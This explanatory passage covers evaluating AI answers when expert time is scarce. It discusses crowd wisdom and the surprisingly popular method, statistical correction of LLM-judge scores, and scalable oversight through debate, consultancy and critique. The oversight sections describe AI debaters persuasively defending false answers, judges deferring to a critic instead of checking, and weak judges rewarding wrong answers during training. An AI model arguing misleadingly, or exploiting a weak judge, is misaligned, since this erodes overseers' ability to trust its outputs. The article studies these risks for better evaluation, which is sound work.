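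Tests with AI models suggest that unanimous mistakes are common on hard questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight AI-generated answers to each medical question it tested. On three benchmarks, all eight answers agreed on 55% to 59% of the questions, and 13% to 22% of these shared answers were wrong. On a harder benchmark, all eight agreed on 29% of the questions, and 79% of the shared answers were wrong. Sending experts only the questions on which the answers disagreed would therefore have worked worst on the questions that most needed an expert.

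*Unanimously Wrong* also tested a way to find some of these errors. Telling the models to argue the other side changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Showing them retrieved evidence against their answer changed 14% to 27% of the wrong ones and 3% to 6% of the right ones. An answer that changes is therefore worth sending to the expert, but this check would miss most of the wrong answers.

A more varied group makes fewer unanimous errors. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. All 15 were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five. If an expert answered every question on which the models disagreed, at most five wrong answers would go unreviewed, but the expert would have to answer at least 205 of the 305 questions. A majority vote would need no expert time, but it was right on 84% of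 the questions, compared with 91% for the best single model. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

Disagreement also doesn't always mean an expert is needed. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies. AI models tended to disagree about the same texts that divided careful human readers, probably because the text or the labelling rule was ambiguous. Sending items to experts based on disagreement may therefore fill their time with items that have no clear answer, while missing confident mistakes.

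### When a crowd can replace an expert

In 2008, Rion Snow and colleagues found that averaging a few non-experts' labels could match a single expert on some simple language tasks. Matching an expert at judging the emotion in news headlines took about four non-experts on average. The finding helped make paid online crowds a common source of labels for language research. The result depended on the kind of task, since any fluent reader can judge whether a headline sounds angry, and averaging removes much of the carelessness and personal taste in individual labels.

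Averaging a crowd's answers can't supply knowledge that nobody in the crowd has. A thousand people who can't read Palmyrene will not translate an inscription correctly by voting. They would need outside help, for instance from AI systems that argue for different answers.

A majority vote can find the right answer even when only a few people in the crowd know it, as long as the others don't lean too strongly toward the wrong one. Suppose 5% know the answer to a yes-or-no question and everyone else guesses by tossing a coin. Each person then has a 52.5% chance of being right, so the majority is right about 69% of the time in a crowd of 101 and about 94% of the time in a crowd of 1,001. But if the question is misleading and 60% of the uninformed people choose the wrong answer, only 43% of the crowd will be right on average, and the majority is more likely to be wrong in a larger crowd.

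### The surprisingly popular method

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to recover the right answer in such cases. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The method then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if it isn't the most popular.

In the main example, people answer whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and predict how others will answer. Most say yes because Philadelphia is the state's largest and best-known city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this can guess why others will get it wrong, so they expect to be in the minority, while people who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them. As a result, "no" gets more votes than the average prediction, and the method picks it.

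Weighting votes by confidence would not reliably solve the problem. In the experiment, people who said yes were about as confident as people who said no. Prelec and colleagues also constructed a simplified version of the Philadelphia question and of a question about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. In their model, the votes and confidence levels are identical for both questions, although the right answers differ:

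| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Share of yes votes predicted by those who say yes | 86% | 50% |
| Share of yes votes predicted by those who say no | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| More popular than predicted | no | yes |

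For Philadelphia, respondents predict on average that 81% will say yes (2/3 × 86% + 1/3 × 71%). Only 67% do, so "no" is surprisingly popular. For Columbia, 67% also say yes, but the average prediction is 42%, so "yes" is surprisingly popular. No method that uses only votes and confidence could get both questions right, because those figures are the same in both columns.

### How well it works

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions judged by dermatologists, and the prices of artworks. Overall, it made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where people usually predicted that answers would split almost evenly, so the method had less opportunity to overturn a majority.

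The art test shows how a majority vote can do worse than the average voter. Professionals judged whether each work was worth more than $30,000. An average professional recognised a $100,000 work as expensive about 30% of the time, but the majority did so only about 10% of the time. Each person knew that expensive works are rare and leaned towards a low price, and the vote counted that shared assumption once for each person. The surprisingly popular method classed a work as expensive if about 25% of the professionals did, rather than 50%.

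Results for forecasts are weaker. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, tested the method on American football games, elections and basketball games. Among all the students who predicted football games, it was right 51.4% of the time, compared with 53.9% for a majority vote. It did better than the majority in three groups: people who scored well on a football quiz, people who scored well on a politics quiz, and the basketball forecasters, who were already knowledgeable. Across these groups, it was right on 534 of 791 forecasts and the majority on 521.5, counting ties as half, a gain of only 1.6 percentage points. Among people who called themselves experts on politics, it was less accurate than the majority. One likely reason for the small gains is that nobody knows the result of a game in advance, whereas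 some people do know the answer to a factual question, such as the capital of Pennsylvania.

### When an informed minority can be recovered

Prelec and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, the method picks the answer best supported by the available evidence. They assumed an infinitely large group whose members reason perfectly from shared background knowledge and independent private evidence, and who know how the votes would split if each answer were true. The method tolerates some departures from these assumptions. For example, people who can't predict the vote and write 50% only move the result closer to the majority's.

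In practice, someone has to vote for the right answer. Cell biologists who counted 46 human chromosomes but trusted the textbook would have voted for 48, so there would have been no informed minority to find. The evidence also has to favour the right answer. If the only handbook on a subject is wrong, everyone who relies on it may vote for the same mistake and correctly predict that the others will too.

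The group must also be large enough that one eccentric person can't decide the result. The smallest groups in the experiments were 12 and 13 dermatologists. Suppose a panel has only five experts. Four say yes, and each of them predicts that 95% of the panel will say yes. The fifth says no. If the fifth predicts that more than 20% will say yes, the average prediction is above the actual 80%, and the method picks "no". The dissenter could be the only one who has read a crucial source, or could have a pet theory that colleagues are known to reject. The votes and predictions can be the same in both cases, so a small panel should ask for the dissenter's reasons.

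The method is therefore better suited to a large group in which the evaluator can't tell who the experts are. If the evaluator does know, it is simpler to ask the experts directly. When a large crowd labels the items first, the predictions can still help the evaluator choose which items to send to the expert. An item is a good candidate if its most popular answer differs from the surprisingly popular one, even if a large majority agreed on the label.

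## Correcting many cheap labels with a few expert ones

If the evaluator only wants a system's average score, an expert can label a random sample of the answers that a crowd or a model judge has labeled. The evaluator can use this sample to measure how far off the cheap labels are and adjust the average, so the expert doesn't have to find every mistake.

Suppose a model judge labels 1,000 answers and accepts 70% of them as correct. An expert has time for 100. The evaluator draws 100 more answers at random from the same source, and the expert and the judge both label them, separately. These 100 answers are the *calibration set*:

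| | Expert: right | Expert: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 59 | 11 | 70 |
| Judge rejects | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The judge accepts wrong answers more often than it rejects right ones, so its 70% is biased despite the large sample. The expert's 62% doesn't have this bias, but it comes from only 100 answers. Its *standard error*, the typical size of the error from sampling answers at random, is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, here from about 52% to 72%.

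### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the first correction in 1978, to estimate a disease's prevalence from an imperfect screening test. It uses two figures from the calibration set. The judge's *sensitivity*, *q*₁, is the share of right answers it accepts, here 59/62 or 0.952. Its *specificity*, *q*₀, is the share of wrong answers it rejects, here 27/38 or 0.711.

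If a share *t* of all answers is right, the judge should accept a share

*p* = *q*₁*t* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − *t*).

Solving for *t* gives the correction:

*t* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

With *p* = 0.70 from the 1,000 answers, the estimate is 0.411 / 0.663, or 62%.

The first equation also shows that the judge's bias depends on the system it is grading. This judge overstates the score of any system that is right less than about 86% of the time and understates the score of any system that is right more often. It also shrinks the differences between systems by about a third, as the model judge in PaperBench did.

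Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a similar judge, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.7. Intervals calculated from its raw scores almost never contained the true score, except at a few true scores where the two kinds of error cancelled out. With 200 calibration items, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time.

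Removing the bias has a cost in precision. If the calibration set has *m*₁ right answers and *m*₀ wrong ones, and the judge alone labels *n* answers, the squared standard error is approximately

[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *t*²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁ ] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)².

In the example, this gives a standard error of 5.4 points, which is worse than the 4.9 points from the expert's labels alone. This is partly because the correction uses the expert's labels only to learn the judge's error rates, and makes no direct use of the fact that 62 of the 100 answers were right. Dividing by 0.663 also makes every chance error about 1.5 times as large. If the judge is close to guessing, the divisor is close to zero and the estimate is useless.

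### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a more general method that doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. The evaluator subtracts the judge's average error on the calibration set from its average score on the large set:

estimate = *p* − average of (judge's label − expert's label),

with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In the example, the judge accepted 70 of the 100 calibration answers and the expert 62, so the judge is 8 points too generous. The estimate is 70% − 8%, or 62% again.

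Its squared standard error has two parts, one for each set of answers:

*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *v*/*m*,

where *m* is the number of calibration items and *v* is the variance of the differences between the judge's and the expert's labels. The difference is +1 for 11 answers, −1 for 3 and 0 for the other 86, so *v* is 0.14 − 0.08², or 0.1336. The squared standard error is 0.00021 + 0.001336, which makes the standard error 3.9 points. An expert working alone would have to label about 152 answers to match that, so the 1,000 cheap labels are worth about 50 further expert ones.

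Correction helps because the judge's errors vary less than the correctness of the answers. Correctness has a variance of 0.62 × 0.38, or 0.236, while the difference between judge and expert has a variance of 0.134. A small sample can therefore estimate the average difference more precisely than the average score.

In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) measured a similar gain on shopping searches. The score was the share of the top four results that were relevant. With 30 human-labelled searches, its standard error was 4.45 points. Adding labels from Claude 3 Sonnet on 60,000 searches lowered the standard error to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled searches would have achieved alone.

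### Why more cheap labels soon stop helping

Labelling more answers with the judge shrinks only the first part of the squared standard error. The second part depends on the expert's 100 labels, and in the example it was already more than six times as large as the first. The table gives results for other numbers of judge labels. Its last column is for a tuned version of the method, which the next section explains.

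| Cheap labels | Standard error | Standard error, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (expert alone) | 4.9 points | 4.9 points |
| 100 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| 300 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| no limit | 3.7 | 3.5 |

Increasing the number of cheap labels from 1,000 to 10,000 gains 0.1 or 0.2 points. If the expert labeled another 100 answers, the tuned figure would fall to 2.6.

Divekar found the same levelling-off. With 30 human labels, 3,000 model-labelled searches gave nearly the same standard error as 60,000. Labelling all 60,000 cost $946, while labelling 3,000 would have cost about $47.

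The table also shows that the untuned method can do harm: with only 100 cheap labels, it is less precise than using the expert's labels alone. *Prediction-Powered Inference* reports two real cases of such harm. In a study of proteins with too few unlabelled examples, the method needed 869 labelled examples to detect an effect that ordinary statistics detected with 652. In a study of deforestation, the method needed 40 labelled examples when it used a deliberately crude prediction model, while ordinary statistics needed 35.

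### Tuning how much the judge counts

The tuned version, called PPI++, avoids this by giving the judge a weight, *w*:

estimate = expert's average + *w* × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the calibration set).

The judge has no influence when *w* = 0, and *w* = 1 gives the untuned method. The estimate is unbiased at any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026), so the weight affects only the precision.

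To find the best weight in the example, consider what an acceptance by the judge is worth. The expert found 59 of the 70 accepted answers right (84%), and 3 of the 30 rejected ones (10%). If the judge accepts one more answer in the large set than expected, that is evidence of 0.84 − 0.10, or 0.74, more right answers. The untuned method counts it as a whole one. The best weight is this difference multiplied by *n*/(*n* + *m*), which allows for chance variation in the large set:

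*w* = 0.743 × 1,000/1,100 = 0.675.

The standard error falls from 3.9 points to 3.6, and the cheap labels are now worth about 80 further expert ones instead of 50.

An evaluator can predict the benefit from *r*, the correlation between the judge's and the expert's labels. The effective number of expert labels is

*m* / (1 − *r*² × *n*/(*n* + *m*)).

In the example, *r*² is 0.49, which gives 181. Unlimited cheap labels would raise this to 100 / (1 − 0.49), or about 197, so this judge can at most roughly double the value of the expert's work.

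*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves how the methods rank in precision for yes-or-no labels when both sets are large random samples from the same population. Prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, in which case they tie. The tuned version of prediction-powered inference is at least as precise as either, and no other method that uses only these labels can reliably beat it. The example follows this order, with standard errors of 3.6 points for the tuned version, 3.9 for the untuned version and 5.4 for Rogan-Gladen.

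Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. They took 414 to 494 comparisons for each of three pairs of models and used a random tenth of the human votes for calibration. The 90% intervals for one model's win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with the tuned method and 35 to 44 with the untuned one. With Rogan-Gladen they were 76 to 96 points wide, which gives very little information about which model is better.

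Even with tuning, the judges added no visible precision here. A standard 90% interval from the 41 to 49 human votes alone would be about 23 to 26 points wide. The judges were weak on these comparisons, with sensitivity and specificity summing to between 1.14 and 1.46, where guessing gives 1. The correction did remove their bias. In several cases, the intervals based on raw judge scores never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits of the data.

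### When the system being graded changes

Rogan-Gladen has one advantage that the ranking leaves out. Suppose the developer releases a better version of the AI system, and the evaluator reuses the old calibration set because the expert has no more time. The new version is right 80% of the time, while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The judge then accepts 82% of its answers, and the methods no longer agree:

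| Method | Estimate (true score: 80%) |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 80% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 74% |
| Tuned version | 70% |

The tuned version does worst because it relies most on the expert's old average of 62%. Prediction-powered inference still subtracts 8 points, although a lenient judge has fewer wrong answers to accept when the system makes fewer mistakes. Lee and colleagues showed this problem in simulations where the share of right answers differed between the two sets. Of the methods they compared, only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased.

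They prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason, but it keeps its advantage only if the judge's error rates stay the same, and a better system's mistakes are often harder to spot. If the judge caught only 50% of the new version's wrong answers instead of 71%, Rogan-Gladen would give 86%. Fresh expert labels on the new system are safer than using either method with old labels. If there are no fresh labels, Rogan-Gladen is the better choice, provided the evaluator has some reason to think the judge handles both versions equally well.

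Lee and colleagues also worked out when Rogan-Gladen is more precise than the expert's labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even with unlimited cheap labels. At 90%, the method is more precise for systems whose true score is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The cheaper GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, which they describe as an easier task.

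### Choosing the calibration items

Prediction-powered inference needs the expert to label a random sample of the answers being scored. The judge probably does well on answers that the expert can check quickly, so labeling only those could hide its bias. For example, if the judge made two false acceptances and two false rejections on 100 easy answers, the correction would be zero, and the evaluator would report the biased 70% with too much confidence.

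The sample can favour some answers if the evaluator knows by how much. Suppose the expert labels 50 answers that the judge accepted and 50 that it rejected. At the rates in the first table, about 42 of the accepted answers and 5 of the rejected ones would be right. That is 47% of the sample, which is far too low as an estimate for the full set, because rejected answers make up half of the sample but only 30% of the full set. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the full set gives 0.7 × 84% + 0.3 × 10%, or about 62%.

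With Rogan-Gladen, the evaluator can also choose how many right and wrong answers to include, since the method estimates the judge's error rate on each kind separately. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for a good judge:

*m*₀ / *m*₁ = (1/*p* − 1) × √( (1 − *q*₀) / (1 − *q*₁) ).

The expert should label more of the kind of answer that the judge mislabels more often. In the example, the best ratio of wrong to right answers is 1.05, so the set should have about 51 wrong answers and 49 right ones, instead of the 38 and 62 from a random draw. This would reduce the standard error from 5.4 points to 5.1.

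Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of about ten right and ten wrong answers to get rough error rates before applying the rule. But nobody knows which answers are wrong until the expert has labelled them. If 38% are wrong, the expert would have to label about 134 answers to find 51 wrong ones, and having 134 labels from a random sample would help more than the better balance. The rule is therefore most useful when the evaluator already has a stock of expert-labelled answers.

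The evaluator must also keep the calibration items away from anyone improving the judge. Arawjo (2026) warns in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that even reading the disagreements and adjusting the judge's instructions makes the judge look more accurate on those items than it is on others, so the correction comes out too small. The expert therefore has to label a separate set for developing the judge.

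### How small the calibration set can be

With 25 expert labels instead of 100, the tuned method in the example has a standard error of about 7 points, compared with 9.7 for the expert labels alone. Adding the judge reduces the error nearly as much as doubling the number of expert labels would, but the 95% interval still runs from about 48% to 76%.

These figures also hold only if the evaluator knows the best weight. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate it from the same few labels, and a bad estimate adds error. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, tested this on more than 50,000 AI answers that people had marked as refusals or not. With few labels, PPI++ cut the error by about 30% for some AI models, but for others it had 20% more error than the human labels alone. It did worst when the automatic labels were nearly all the same, because the formula for the weight divides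 by their variance. Adding a constant to that divisor, which pulls the weight towards zero, changed the 20% increase in error to a reduction of about 10%.

Arawjo's software instead draws repeated samples from the labelled items and calculates the share in which the judge's weight would be at least a half. It then mixes that share with the estimated weight. With 25 labels, the estimated weight makes up 25/45 of the mix, and this fraction rises with more labels. The software also widens the interval to reflect uncertainty about the weight.

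Arawjo demonstrates the software with 25 human labels, but the main simulations used 15, 30 and 80. The simulations measured how often a corrected comparison showed a difference between equally good systems, which should happen 5% of the time. Across nine statistical tests, the average rates were between 4.4% and 5.3%, and the worst case was 12.5%. When the labelled items were not a random sample, the worst case for an ordinary two-group comparison rose from 10% to 21%.

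Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system or condition, and the software gives no result with fewer than 15. On this evidence, a random sample of 25 can support a valid interval if the method allows for uncertainty in the weight, but the interval will be wide. Arawjo also advises against using a judge whose *r*² is below 0.2 and suggests aiming for at least 0.4. Even at 0.4, adding 300 judge labels to 30 human ones helps only about as much as adding 17 human labels.

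A small calibration set may also contain no disagreements between the judge and the expert. A judge that errs on 5% of answers has a 28% chance of matching the expert on all 25. The estimated correction and its uncertainty would then both be zero, as if the judge were perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary items to the labelled set, one false acceptance and one false rejection. They leave the estimated bias at zero but keep its uncertainty above zero.

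### Why high agreement is no substitute

The correction can be necessary even when the judge agrees well with the expert. The judge in the example has a kappa of 0.69, which is substantial agreement on the usual scale, but its score is still 8 points too high.

Arawjo gives an example with real data. Trained raters scored 860 student essays on four topics, and their scores showed no significant difference between topics. The average score of six AI judges had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the human scores on a sample of 30 essays per topic. Yet a standard test on the AI scores found a difference between topics that chance would produce about twice in 10,000 tries. The judges had scored essays on one topic too high and those on another slightly too low.

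After correction, the difference was no longer significant. When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random samples of human-scored essays, the corrected method would have led to a false finding 3.7% of the time. Using only the 30 human scores per topic gave the same rate, so the main effect of the uncorrected AI judges here was to create a false result.

### What the correction leaves unrepaired

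The correction changes the average but leaves the individual labels as they were. Among the 1,000 answers in the example, about 110 wrong ones are still marked right and about 30 right ones are still marked wrong. Knowing that the average should be 62% doesn't help a developer who wants to find which answers to fix or to train a new system on the labels.

The overall average can also be right while the averages for individual subjects are wrong. Suppose half of the answers are about chemistry and half about physics, and the judge is 16 points too generous in chemistry and accurate in physics. Subtracting 8 points from both subjects gives the right overall average, but leaves chemistry 8 points too high and physics 8 points too low. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) identifies such uneven accuracy as a source of biased and unstable evaluations, and proposes estimating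 the judge's error rates separately for different groups of answers. This requires expert labels in every group. A judge may also prefer one AI system's style, so comparing two systems requires separate calibration items for each.

### When the expert is wrong

All of these methods treat the expert's label as the truth. Lee and colleagues state this assumption and note that when qualified people hold different defensible views, the evaluator may first have to redefine what the score measures.

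Suppose instead that each answer is plainly right or wrong, and that the expert mislabels 10% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. If the true score is *t*, the expert accepts a fraction 0.9*t* + 0.1(1 − *t*) of the answers. The observed 62% then corresponds to a true score of 65%. The error is larger for better systems. If a system is right 90% of the time, the expert accepts only 82% of its answers, and every method in this section will estimate that 82% instead of the true 90%.

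An expert's mistakes can bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose the expert accepts 62 of 100 answers, and 10 of the 100 labels are wrong. If all 10 are wrong answers that the expert accepted, the true share of right answers in the sample is 52%. If all 10 are right answers that the expert rejected, it is 72%. More labels from the same expert would narrow the interval around 62% without moving it closer to the truth.

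An evaluator can estimate the expert's accuracy from other experts' labels or from items with trusted answers, then apply the Rogan-Gladen formula a second time to correct for the expert's errors. If the expert is 90% accurate on both kinds of answer, the corrected estimate is (0.62 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8, or 65%. It is 67% if the expert is 85% accurate and 63% if the expert is 95% accurate. When the expert's accuracy is uncertain, the evaluator can report this range next to the interval for chance error.

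The correction also misses any mistakes that the expert and the judge share. If both wrongly accepted 5 of the 59 answers in the top left of the first table, the true share of right answers in the sample would be 57%, and the judge would look more accurate than it is.

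## Helping non-experts judge with AI debate and critique

Statistical correction fixes an average score but doesn't change the individual non-expert labels. To make those labels more accurate, an evaluator can give non-experts an AI system's arguments to assess. Such methods are part of *scalable oversight*, which aims to let people supervise AI work they could not judge without help.

AI debate and critique rest on the idea that judging an argument can be easier than finding the answer. Few people could quickly find two numbers that multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 × 97 works. Likewise, someone who can't read Palmyrene might still check two proposed translations against a dictionary entry that an AI system has found. These methods stop helping when the argument depends on something the judge can't check, such as whether a worn letter on the stone is the one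 in the dictionary.

### Sandwiching

Before relying on such help, an evaluator needs to know whether it works. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a test called *sandwiching*, because the AI system's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts:

1. Non-experts label a set of items with the AI system's help.
2. Experts who took no part in the first step label the same items.
3. The evaluator compares the two sets of labels, and also measures how well the non-experts and the AI system do alone.

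If the AI system alone is as accurate as the people it assists, the people add nothing.

Sandwiching uses expert time to validate the method, so experts don't have to label every item. Suppose an expert needs 15 minutes per item. Labelling 100 items for the test takes 25 hours, while labelling all 5,000 would take 1,250 hours. If the assisted non-experts match the expert on 85 of the 100, the 95% interval for their agreement rate is 77% to 91%. That range applies to the other 4,900 items only if they resemble the 100.

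Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran an early version on two sets of questions with existing answer keys, one of exam questions and one of timed reading comprehension. People who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone or people without it. This was encouraging because free chat is about the simplest help one could offer, but doing better than both is easier than matching experts.

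### Debate, consultancy and critique

More structured methods fix who argues and what the judge sees. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* in 2018. In a typical version:

1. Two AI systems, often copies of one model, each receive an answer to defend.
2. Each writes an opening argument without seeing the other's.
3. In later rounds, each reads the previous round and replies.
4. The judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks an answer.

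In *consultancy*, only one AI system argues for an answer, which may be wrong, while the judge asks questions. Researchers mainly use it as a comparison, to see what happens when a judge hears only one side. In *critique*, one AI system answers and another looks for errors in the answer.

| Method | Who argues | What the judge reads | What the judge decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | two AI systems, one for each answer | both sides' arguments | which answer is right |
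| Consultancy | one AI system, for one answer | that side's arguments and replies | which answer is right |
| Critique | one AI system answers, another criticises | the answer and the criticism | whether the answer is right |

Results before 2025 depended heavily on whether the debaters could see information that the judge could not. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) and Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) hid the text from the judge but not from the debaters, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Some of that benefit probably came from learning what the text contained. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) removed this advantage, debate did not consistently beat an AI judge answering directly. Labelling in a small field is closer to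 this last case, since a non-expert can often read the same books as the expert but lacks the skill to use them.

### A test with 507 people

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without a hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten technical topics such as nuclear fusion and exoplanets. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over each pair, with three turns of up to 100 words each. In the basic experiment, non-experts chose a statement, read one debate and chose again.

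One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The debater with the true statement said that the United States had banned such flights, and cited Concorde as proof that such planes existed. The other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Judges can settle this only if they already know about Concorde, because they have no other way to check either debater's confident claim.

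Carro and colleagues analysed answers from 507 people across five experiments. The main results were:

| Method | Sample | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Majority vote after debate | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Confidence-weighted vote after debate | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

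The headline gain is therefore based on 92 people, not 507. Of these, 19 changed from the wrong answer to the right one and four did the reverse, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. People changed their answers more often with consultancy, but 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The comparison between debate and consultancy is less secure. The final accuracies differ by about 9 points, which chance could easily produce, and the debate group started 10 points lower. The case for debate therefore depends on how people's answers changed rather than on their final accuracy. No group read a neutral summary of the facts, so the experiments can't show that hearing two sides works better than a plain explanation.

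Accuracy started below 50% partly because Carro and colleagues made the false statements plausible and balanced the sample so that about half of the people began with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 62% to 70% among people who began with a true belief and from 20% to 44% among those who began with a false one, so the second group was still wrong more often than right.

Carro and colleagues formed the voting groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate. In a separate experiment, 127 people discussed the question in small groups after reading a debate, and their accuracy barely changed, from 63% to 62%.

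The answer key also has a weakness, because no domain expert checked the statements. For example, it labels as true the claim that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs", and as false the claim that nobody has yet achieved this. Whether those labels are right depends on what counts as an organ.

### What 57.6% is worth as a label

With 92 people, the 95% interval around 57.6% runs from 47% to 67%. The study therefore shows that debate improved people's answers, but not that they became better than guessing.

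Even if the 57.6% figure were exact, judgments with that accuracy would make very poor labels. About 42 in every 100 would be wrong, so a perfect system would score about 58%. A system that is right 90% of the time would score 56%, and one that is right 60% of the time would score 52%, so a gap of 30 points would shrink to less than 5. The Rogan-Gladen correction could restore the gap on average, but it would make every chance error about 6.6 times as large.

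Adding more judges would improve accuracy only slowly. If judges erred independently and were each right 57.6% of the time, it would take about 70 of them for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time. But people who read the same debate are unlikely to err independently.

Confidence is more useful. In the pooled debate data from Carro and colleagues, answers that people gave with a confidence of at least 85 were 75% accurate, compared with 61% for all answers. Only 28% of the answers met that threshold. An evaluator with 1,000 items could accept those 280 or so labels and send the rest to an expert. This would save about a quarter of the expert's time but leave about 70 wrong labels in the key.

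### Mixed results for AI judges

When AI models judged the same debates, some scores rose and others fell. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%.

GPT-5.2 was right far more often without a debate than people were after one, probably because the facts were in its training data. For these statements, an evaluator would have got better labels by asking the model directly. Debate can help more with questions the judge can't already answer, but the debaters may not be able to answer those either.

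### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies when argument improves an AI judge's labels. Developers use such labels as rewards when they train AI systems, so if the judge accepts wrong answers, the system learns to produce more of them.

In their version, one copy of a strong model proposes an answer to a programming or logic problem. Another copy critiques the answer and may agree or disagree with it. A weaker model, the judge, then labels the answer right or wrong. The judge's score is *macro-F1*, the average of its F1 on right answers and its F1 on wrong ones. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

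The last two columns below show the share of the judge's correct verdicts, in a reviewed sample, for which the judge had checked the answer for itself.

| Strong model and judge | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
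| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic was clearly better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's view instead of checking it. In all five pairs, the strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone was not enough for debate to help.

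In the three successful pairs, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Leaving out the later rounds changed at most 6% of verdicts, so using a single critique for labelling would save effort.

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the three successful pairs were also the most capable. A simpler prompt for the judge halved the large Qwen pair's gain, to 7.3 points. Still, an evaluator can check the condition before using a critic by comparing the critic's accuracy with the judge's on items with expert labels. A small set may not be enough to show which is more accurate. If the two disagree on 15 items and the critic is right on 10 of them, a critic that was only as accurate as the judge would do at least that well 15% of the time.

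### Letting the debaters concede

In standard debate, debaters must keep defending a fixed answer even after the other side has shown it to be wrong. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead had two AI systems look for the exact point where they disagreed, and allowed either to adopt the other's answer. On expert-level questions, weak AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method, compared with 49.2% with standard debate.

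The judge matters less here because it decides only the disputes that remain. Suppose both systems end up right on 50% of questions, agree on the same wrong answer on 20%, and disagree on 30%. A judge who accepts every agreement and tosses a coin for the rest is right 65% of the time. Even a judge who decided every dispute correctly would reach only 80%, because they would still accept the wrong answers on which both systems agree.

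The method thus gives much of the judge's job to the systems being supervised. Jiang and colleagues assume that these systems generally follow instructions and reason reliably. This assumption is reasonable when two models help label somebody else's answers, but much less so when the models have something to gain from the verdict.

### Benchmarks without an answer key

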